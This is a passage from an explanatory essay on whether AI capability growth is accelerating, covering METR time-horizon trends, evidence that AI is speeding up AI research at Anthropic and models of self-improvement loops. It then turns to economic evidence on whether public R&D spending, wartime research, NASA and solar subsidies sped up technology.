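A shrinking doubling time could mean that growth keeps accelerating, or that it sped up once and then settled at a new constant rate. Epoch AI tried to tell these apart in April 2026 by testing eight curve shapes on four measures: its own ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, which for the time horizon means ordinary exponential growth, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches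 infinity at a finite date.

A curve with enough parameters can fit almost any past data, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and forecast the scores of later ones. It then added one more model to the fit and forecast again, repeating this until the end of the data. Epoch ranked the curves mainly by their forecast errors over the next six months, then checked whether dropping a single model would change the ranking.

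On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line fit the data clearly worse than a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which fit best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On that reading, AI capability grew exponentially at one rate and then at a higher one.

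The result doesn't rule out continued acceleration, since several curves that keep bending upwards forecast nearly as well. METR's shorter doubling time in November doesn't settle the matter either. The 131-day figure averages the slow years before reasoning models with the fast years after them, so an average over recent models alone would be shorter even if the pace had not changed since 2024. There is some sign of a further increase at Anthropic, where METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

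None of the eight curves in Epoch's comparison has a ceiling, so the test could show that progress had sped up but not whether an S-curve would have forecast better. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch already knew about reasoning models when it chose which curves to compare.

A single line fitted best only on WeirdML, which tightly limits attempts and tools. AI companies have not focused on training models to work within such limits. In programming and mathematics, automatic checks can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and developers reinforce what worked. The speed-up may therefore be smaller, or absent, on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

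### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge and two colleagues, fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve matches the data very closely, and its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up in absolute terms, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had placed any such point far in the future.

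An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the inflection point with a horizon of around three hours, so a curve that passes near it must level off below about six hours. Opus 4.6 reached twice that ceiling in the month Ge and colleagues posted their paper. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, could just fit under the ceiling, but a horizon of a work week would exceed it.

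The close fit was less impressive than it looked, because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. By their measure, a 30% miss on GPT-5 is an error of nearly an hour, while missing GPT-2 entirely is an error of two seconds. The last few models therefore determine the curve, and six years of earlier doublings hardly affect it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison with METR's exponential unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

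They also proposed a more complex model, in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In this model, the language model curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve has its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Under this model, reasoning was at half its maximum in June 2026 and the base model was already past half, so together they could raise the horizon by less than a factor of four after that. Cotra's version of the long-run trend puts the horizon at less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, which implies less than 10 hours in June. The horizon should then never pass 40 hours, and METR's November figure is already about that high. One noisy measurement can't refute the model, but for the model to be right,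 growth would have to stop almost at once.

Ge and colleagues did not offer either curve as a firm forecast, and their main argument still holds even though the dates were wrong. If each technique follows an S-curve and the gains multiply, total growth can look exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving, and it ends when they stop. Kurzweil says much the same about computing, but he expects the next method to arrive on time, while Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that it will.

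### What the hours on the chart mean

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend but question the use of human time to measure it. METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AIs solved it, and compared the results with human time. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

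When they hid whole families of tasks, their curves predicted the results better than METR's approach did on all twelve scores they tried. The gains came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, whose estimated horizons changed substantially.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's general ability score from the same analysis, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's original horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's straight line may therefore measure ability well but hours poorly, at least in that stretch. It would then be more like a straight line on the ECI, which shows steady progress in a unit with no obvious meaning outside the tests.

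Errors in the human times affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. Such an error could have arisen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

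A more basic complaint is that METR tests what AI companies train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that then determined the leading models' horizons, and most were hacking puzzles or machine-learning exercises. OpenAI had openly targeted both skills. One or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably, so training for these skills could have this effect even if the company had no interest in METR's chart.

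### Work without an answer key

METR's original paper found that models performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, so METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve at test design, where METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these ratings have no unit, so nobody can say whether the improvement was exponential.

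Data from ordinary work inside AI companies do have a unit, and they give far shorter time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with METR-style horizons that he derived from ECI scores. For matching models at 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives soon, were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

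The derived horizon for the frontier on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These ratios are larger partly because the frontier model was probably stronger than the models the companies had measured, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison.

Some critics doubt that the ECI is the right starting point. Naam replies in an addendum that METR's own figures give a similar gap without it. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of around eight hours, which is about 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

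Other critics suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies. Such a lead could matter for the frontier, but it can't explain a 33-fold gap between two measurements of matching models. Outsiders also can't check whether it exists. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

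The objection with the most force concerns impossible tasks. METR designed its tasks to be solvable, but employees may ask for things that nobody could deliver, perhaps because the request is muddled or the data don't exist. The formula for p shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an AI does just as well as on METR's tasks whenever success is possible:

| Share of tasks nobody could complete | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
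|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

If 20% of real requests were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon. A share just under that would be enough by itself to produce a gap as large as the one with OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the share is so high, and messiness probably accounts for much of the difference. But 80% is a bad level for comparing a clean test with real work, and a comparison at 50% would be far more informative.

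Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, which bears more directly on exponential growth. Impossible tasks can't easily explain this, because a constant share of them would shorten every horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time. Employees may have delegated harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The record also covers only four months, in which METR's recent trend would produce little more than one doubling.

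### What would reveal a bend

On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate at the halfway point is half of what it was at the start. If AI time horizons followed such a curve, their doubling time should have lengthened well before they neared the ceiling. On METR's tasks, it has shortened.

Suppose that November's 40 hours were nevertheless the halfway point of an S-curve that began by doubling every 3.6 months. The ceiling would be 80 hours, and the horizon would reach about 64 hours in late June 2027. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours by then. That is 2.5 times as long, a gap only slightly larger than the measurement error in January, when the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. To tell the curves apart, several models in a row would have to fall near one or the other. A result near 160 hours would rule out a ceiling of 80 hours but not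 a higher one.

METR would also need enough tasks that take several hundred hours, preferably with actual human completion times, because it can't measure how much better a model is if the model passes every task. Nguyen and Fithian warn that for tasks this long, difficulty might rise more steeply with human time, or hardly rise at all. A steeper rise would slow the growth of the horizon even if ability kept improving as before. Plotting ability scores beside the horizons would help distinguish this from a real slowdown, which should appear in both.

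To track progress on ordinary work, OpenAI and Google could test each new model on the same sample of employees' tasks, excluding those that people also failed to complete, and publish its 50% horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the horizon started low but doubled about every four months, AI performance on real work would be growing at the same exponential rate as on the benchmarks, a few years behind. A doubling time that kept lengthening would suggest that the gains from training on checkable tasks were running out before they reached other kinds of work.

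## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI progress has sped up since 2024, AI itself may be part of the reason. Researchers at AI companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments that help produce the next model. This is the most direct form so far of the feedback Kurzweil described. It can keep accelerating progress only if it outweighs the effect Jones describes, in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

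### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic let METR study the question from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

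The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend would be about 15. METR's overall judgement, based partly on non-public evidence, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

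The estimate varies considerably with the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are misleading.

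A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone fit a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, keeps adding to progress every month.

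METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developments". METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust, though they can still debate the benchmark trend.

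The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

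### How labour and R&D compute combine

AI can help researchers a great deal and still speed up progress much less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a model by Greenblatt,

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Software progress here means improvement from better methods and data rather than larger training runs. Labour includes help from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour speed-up as one where Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work, including meetings, in every hour. In the table, each multiple is relative to what the earlier trend would have given.

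| Labour | R&D compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The last two rows are central to a dispute over METR's 80% figure. Anthropic could have doubled its pace with 3.5 times the labour, or with twice the labour and twice the R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the company had a strong incentive to choose the second, because each extra chip for testing ideas and code is worth more once AI supplies more of them. In this model, if the price per unit of compute is the same however much a company uses, the most profitable response to doubled labour is to double R&D compute too.

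When both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credited to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's labour and 36% for R&D compute, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. He says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. Within the equation, it holds as long as labour's exponent is below 0.625.

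METR's finding about training compute does not refute his argument, since a company can move chips to experiments without training larger models. But he describes an incentive without measuring its effect. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers. Even a figure for R&D alone would support his argument only if it showed growth above the earlier trend, because steady growth in compute was already part of the earlier pace. And if extra chips were scarce, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI's share would be higher.

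Which attribution to use also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then taking away the AI would undo both effects, and it is fair to credit AI with the whole 80%. Taking away only the extra compute would reduce a doubled pace to about 1.5 times the old one, which is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to slow AI down by limiting R&D compute.

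The dispute also affects estimates of how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace. Training compute grew no faster than before, so software progress had to speed up by more than a factor of two; she uses two to three. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, she estimates roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. The squaring assumes that R&D compute stayed on its old trend. If compute rose in step with labour, a two- to threefold rise in labour would have been enough, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

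More direct evidence suggests a large effect but doesn't settle its size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than staff's own estimates. But the experiment covers only one task, with an easily measured goal, and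 compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

### When the loop sustains itself and when it runs away

A self-improvement loop is self-sustaining if AI keeps improving at a constant percentage rate without more human researchers or chips, and runaway if that rate rises under the same conditions. Anthropic is adding both staff and chips, so a faster pace there isn't enough to tell which kind of loop it has.

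Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, had derived the conditions a month earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a version of Jones's formula:

(dA/dt)/A = δR^λ A^(−β)

A is now the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. β has the same role as in Jones's formula, and a λ below 1 allows for duplicated research. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that a 1% improvement in A raises its research output by η%. R is then proportional to A^η, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λη − β). Everything depends on the ratio

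r = λη / β.

Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1, because the extra research just makes up for the extra difficulty, and hyperbolic if r is above 1. Suppose, for example, that λ and β are both 1, so that each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the last, and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Research output after one doubling | Time for the second doubling | Outcome |
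|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 8.5 months | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 4.2 months | The formula reaches infinity after 20.5 months |

AI can't yet do all the research, and this adds a second condition. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip delivers on tasks that AI can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The ratio above is the return to efficiency. The return to capability is

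r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β),

where a 1% improvement in A shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The loop runs away only if both returns are above 1. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that could do half of all research tasks could raise research output to at most about six times what humans manage alone, however cheap it became. In the other direction, an AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient just spreads the same chips over more work.

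### Estimates of the loop's strength

Forecasters reached very different conclusions within about six weeks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts the other way after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI.

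| Source | Date | Estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | September 2026 | Loop 5–10 times too weak to sustain itself | Sharply diminishing returns to research |
| Tadepalli | October 2026 | Loop runs away in 49% of simulations | Past growth in efficiency and time horizons |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation | Acceleration that compounds |
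| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment, more than any other source |

Tadepalli's 49% comes from a return to capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and a return to efficiency of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of his simulations. He uses time horizons to estimate capability, so faster growth in them would change his answer less than one might expect.

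His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which probably makes a runaway look too likely. In Greenblatt's formula, if R&D compute stays fixed, research output rises only with the 0.55 power of labour. Roughly combining the two models multiplies the return to efficiency by 0.55, which lowers it from 1.07 to 0.59. Progress would then slow unless developers kept adding chips.

If Naam's measure of strength is comparable, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, below Tadepalli's whole interval. One of Naam's reasons was that progress showed no runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that reason for at least one company, but doesn't refute his conclusion, because handing a large share of research to AI can raise the pace for a while even if r is well below 1. Naam expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology, and concedes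 that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages to see which the new evidence supports. Better models clearly gave Anthropic much more research labour than he had expected. The extra labour sped up progress without running into a shortage of compute, which counts against economists who thought the shortage would limit progress immediately, though it could still do so later. He thinks the last stage, from research effort to better models, is only a little stronger than he had believed. He assumes that growth in compute had not sped up, so if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its R&D compute, the evidence against a compute shortage is weaker.

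Davidson therefore thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he had believed, but that whether a runaway would follow "could go either way". These are separate forecasts, so the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher can be right even if Naam is right about the loop. Davidson estimates that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway.

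Several calculations support the 2027 date, but they rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. A simple extrapolation of the labour gains reported by Anthropic staff gave mid-2028.

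METR's uncertainty matters more than the spread between those methods. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only 1.23 times. That is within what Greenblatt had predicted before the assessment, so it would have been no reason to revise a forecast.

Cotra's extrapolation is explicitly conditional. If AI lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, that speedup will soon produce better AI, which shortens the time further, and the gains compound. But r measures whether they do compound, so the extrapolation illustrates how fast a runaway would be and can't show that one is under way.

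### Measurements that would decide between them

The dispute over R&D compute is the quickest to settle, because AI companies already have the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs, and gives a first snapshot of both. Monthly figures going back to 2024 that separated experiments from training runs and customer use would show whether R&D compute had risen as far above its old trend as labour had.

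In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop runs away, more than all the other inputs together. The loop ran away in none of the cases in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that dropping some doubtful statistical assumptions could change existing estimates of this rate by close to a factor of ten. Much of the apparent gain may also come from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. To test this, developers could train models of several sizes with old and new methods and compare the compute each method needs to reach the same score. If the new methods saved little compute at a fixed size, a loop without extra chips would be weaker than past trends suggest.

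Such data come from observing companies that change everything at once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for experiments instead, because experts looking at the same record disagree widely. A company could give similar teams the same AI but different compute budgets for a few months, which would directly measure the 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula. It could also repeat METR's randomised pilot on many research tasks, with one group working without AI.

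Further AECI scores will help too. If the steeper trend continues, Anthropic's best model should gain about 29 points over the next year. If the pace doubles again, it should gain closer to 58, a difference large enough to detect despite the noise. But even a 58-point gain would be evidence of a runaway only if Anthropic's R&D compute and staff had not grown fast enough to explain it.

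## Whether public spending and national strategies speed technology up

Economists find it hard to isolate the effect of public research spending because several things change in a country at once. Governments also tend to fund fields that already look promising, so a funded technology may improve quickly for other reasons. NASA, for example, looked for companies that already had useful space technology, and those companies might have grown anyway.

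Public money can also displace private money. If a government hires 1,000 specialised engineers and no others are available, private projects lose 1,000 engineers and total research stays the same. Public spending can instead increase private research. For example, a laboratory that a company builds for a military contract may make a civilian project cheap enough to be worth trying.

Long delays make any effect of public spending harder to see. According to a Congressional Budget Office working paper by Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (2026), the US government spent $179 billion on research and development in 2024, about half of it on defence. Agencies typically spend about three quarters of a year's research funding within two years but can take seven years to spend it all. Productivity responds even later, after many other things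 have changed too.

Researchers therefore look for money that arrived for reasons unconnected with a technology's prospects. Wars and rivalries have supplied much of it.

### Research that wars paid for

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts for research, including work on radar and penicillin. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, in *America, Jump-Started* (2023), used the patents from these contracts to measure how much wartime research each county had done in each field. Inventors went on to patent more in the counties and fields where the office had funded more research, and the gap lasted into the 1970s. High-tech employment also grew in those counties.

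The needs of the war determined which fields the office funded, which makes the comparison more reliable. But the office was in a hurry and chose strong contractors, so some of these places may already have been growing, and some of their inventors may have moved from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat also found that American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields the office had funded. This is better evidence that public money changed the direction of technology than that it raised the overall pace.

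In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested directly for displacement, using data on 26 industries in mostly rich OECD countries over 23 years and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. To exclude spending that was drawn to already promising technology, they took each year's change in a country's total defence research and assigned it to industries in fixed proportions. A war raises research spending far more in aerospace than in textiles, whatever the prospects of either industry.

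They found that a 10% increase in government research funding led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. In 2002, the US government spent about $3.0 billion on defence research in aerospace products. By this estimate, that led companies to spend another $1.9 billion, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised yearly growth in total factor productivity by only 0.005 percentage points. At that rate, the extra research would take two centuries to make the economy 1% more productive.

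### What a dollar of public research returns

Civilian research seems to do considerably more. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) read budget documents, speeches and committee reports to find out why US research funding had changed. They classified 257 large increases and cuts at five agencies between 1947 and 2019, and set aside 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation, budget pressures or energy shocks. Then they tracked productivity for up to 15 years after the remaining changes, adjusting for earlier trends in productivity, private research and the stock market.

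Productivity barely changed for several years after the government increased research funding. It then rose slowly, and after 15 years it was about 0.2% higher for each 1% that the new funding had added to the government's research capital (its accumulated research spending, minus depreciation). Part of this gain was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools and roads after increases in civilian research funding.

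To isolate the direct effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1% more civilian research capital raises business productivity by about 0.06%. Civilian research capital has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs 0.039% of GDP. If the whole economy gained as much as businesses did, GDP would be 0.06% higher each year, a return of about $1.50 a year for each dollar of added capital. Their own, more careful calculations put the return at $1.40 to $2.10.

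Such a high return suggests that the United States has spent far too little on civilian research, but it does not mean that the government could easily double the pace of technology. Doubling the stock of civilian research capital would multiply productivity by 2^0.06, or about 1.04. With TFP growing at 1% a year, that is a one-time gain equal to about four years of progress. The return is high mainly because the stock is small. Fieldhouse and Mertens can credit the stock with at least a fifth of postwar TFP growth because it grew many times larger over that period.

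Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect of defence research. This is compatible with the results of Moretti and colleagues, who estimated a gain too small to show up in national totals. One possible reason is secrecy. Another is that defence agencies spend more on developing products than on basic science. Past cuts to reduce the deficit fell mostly on defence research, and in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that cutting civilian research instead could do more damage to growth.

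### The moon landing as a test

Most of the extra civilian money in these data went to NASA, yet the closest study of NASA's contracts found little sign of wider benefits. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, had to identify places that would have attracted space money regardless of how NASA judged their prospects. They took a list of the technologies required for space travel from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already worked on those technologies.

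NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published paper, Kantor said that space industries in the well-placed counties grew by 35% to 50% compared with others. But those industries did not become much more productive, and neither neighbouring counties nor other local industries benefited. The effects were not much bigger even by the early 1990s.

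Each dollar of space spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). The 2023 draft put the figure at $1.60, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the method used. Both versions found no local technological spillovers.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kantor and Whalley compared places, so their method would miss the benefit of an invention that helped factories everywhere. They also looked only at manufacturing and left out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres. National totals include all of this, but they cover only one event like Sputnik. Much else changed in America in the decade after 1957, and statistical controls cannot fully separate the effect of the space programme from the rest. The return to civilian research is therefore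 probably high, but it could be well below the published range.

The moon programme is strong evidence that public spending can speed up a single technology. Kennedy set the goal in 1961, when the country was far from able to meet it, and astronauts landed eight years later. Kantor describes the programme as speeding up ideas that already existed. However, after the last landing in 1972, nobody returned for the rest of the century. The government had brought the capability forward, but it had not started a trend that could continue when the money stopped.

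### How four countries paid for cheap solar power

Solar power did start such a trend. Bell Labs, a private American laboratory, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Its early customers were satellite builders, who cared little about price. After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government paid for research on cheaper panels and bought them in batches with rising standards. It then cut the budget heavily in the 1980s.

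Japan, which had started its own research programme in 1974, began subsidising solar panels on ordinary roofs in 1994. It paid up to half the cost at first and less as prices fell. By 2004, Japanese companies were making about half of the world's solar cells. Germany went further in 2000 with a law that guaranteed owners a fixed price for solar electricity for twenty years. By 2012, Germany had about a third of the world's solar capacity, although it gets relatively little sun.

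Many of those panels came from China. Chinese companies had built factories to supply German buyers, using cheap land and credit from local governments. When export demand weakened after the financial crisis, state banks kept lending, and from 2011 a national guaranteed price for solar electricity created a large market at home. China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. Gregory Nemet's history *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) broadly credits the United States with developing the technology, Germany with creating a mass market and China with making the product cheap.

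This sequence fits the engineering breakdown by Kavlak and colleagues, who found that bigger factories became the largest single cause of falling costs only after 2001, when German demand and Chinese production took off.

It is much harder to show that the subsidies changed the pace. The same study's figures imply that module costs fell by about 9% a year in the first period and 11% in the second. Solar prices are so erratic, by Farmer and Lafond's measure, that an eleven-year average is uncertain by four or five percentage points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. The subsidies may have mattered by preventing the slowdown that Wright's law predicts when a market stops growing, since demand from satellites, calculators and remote cabins would not have required a thousand-megawatt factory.

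*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) addresses the missing comparison with a model in which solar manufacturers compete and decide how much to invest in better technology, knowing that subsidies will affect their sales. Todd Gerarden concluded that a subsidy in one country also increases the use of solar power elsewhere, because manufacturers sell their improved panels worldwide. German electricity customers therefore paid for progress that also benefited other countries, as well as the Chinese firms that drove German ones out of business. Germany's Q-Cells, the world's largest solar cell maker in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012.

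The effect of China's manufacturing subsidies on innovation is less clear. Robin Burgess, John Van Reenen and colleagues compared Chinese cities and found that local support for solar production and research led to more patents and more output. But in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, a preliminary draft based on firms' patents, Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) find that increased Chinese competition reduced innovation. That is plausible, since cheap standard panels leave less profit for anyone trying something different. Solyndra, an American company that made tube-shaped panels, went bankrupt in 2011 after the price of ordinary panels collapsed, despite a federal loan guarantee of $535 million.

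Subsidies can also push prices below costs, and the lower prices can look like technical progress. In 2024, Chinese companies sold solar panels for around 10 cents a watt, and several of the largest lost a lot of money. Prices will rise somewhat if the weaker firms close.

### Two strategies that missed

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The ministry bet on machines with many processors working in parallel, programmed in formal logic, and spent about $400 million.

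The engineers built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary chips had kept improving. If chips become twice as good every two years, a design fixed at the start of a ten-year project has to compete at the end with standard products 32 times as good as those available when it began. Logic programming also proved a poor route to machines that understand language. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone who asked.

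The project may have done more for computing abroad than in Japan. The US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain its Alvey programme, partly out of fear of Japan. Dafoe and others describe this kind of rivalry, but here the governments were responding to an advance that Japan never achieved.

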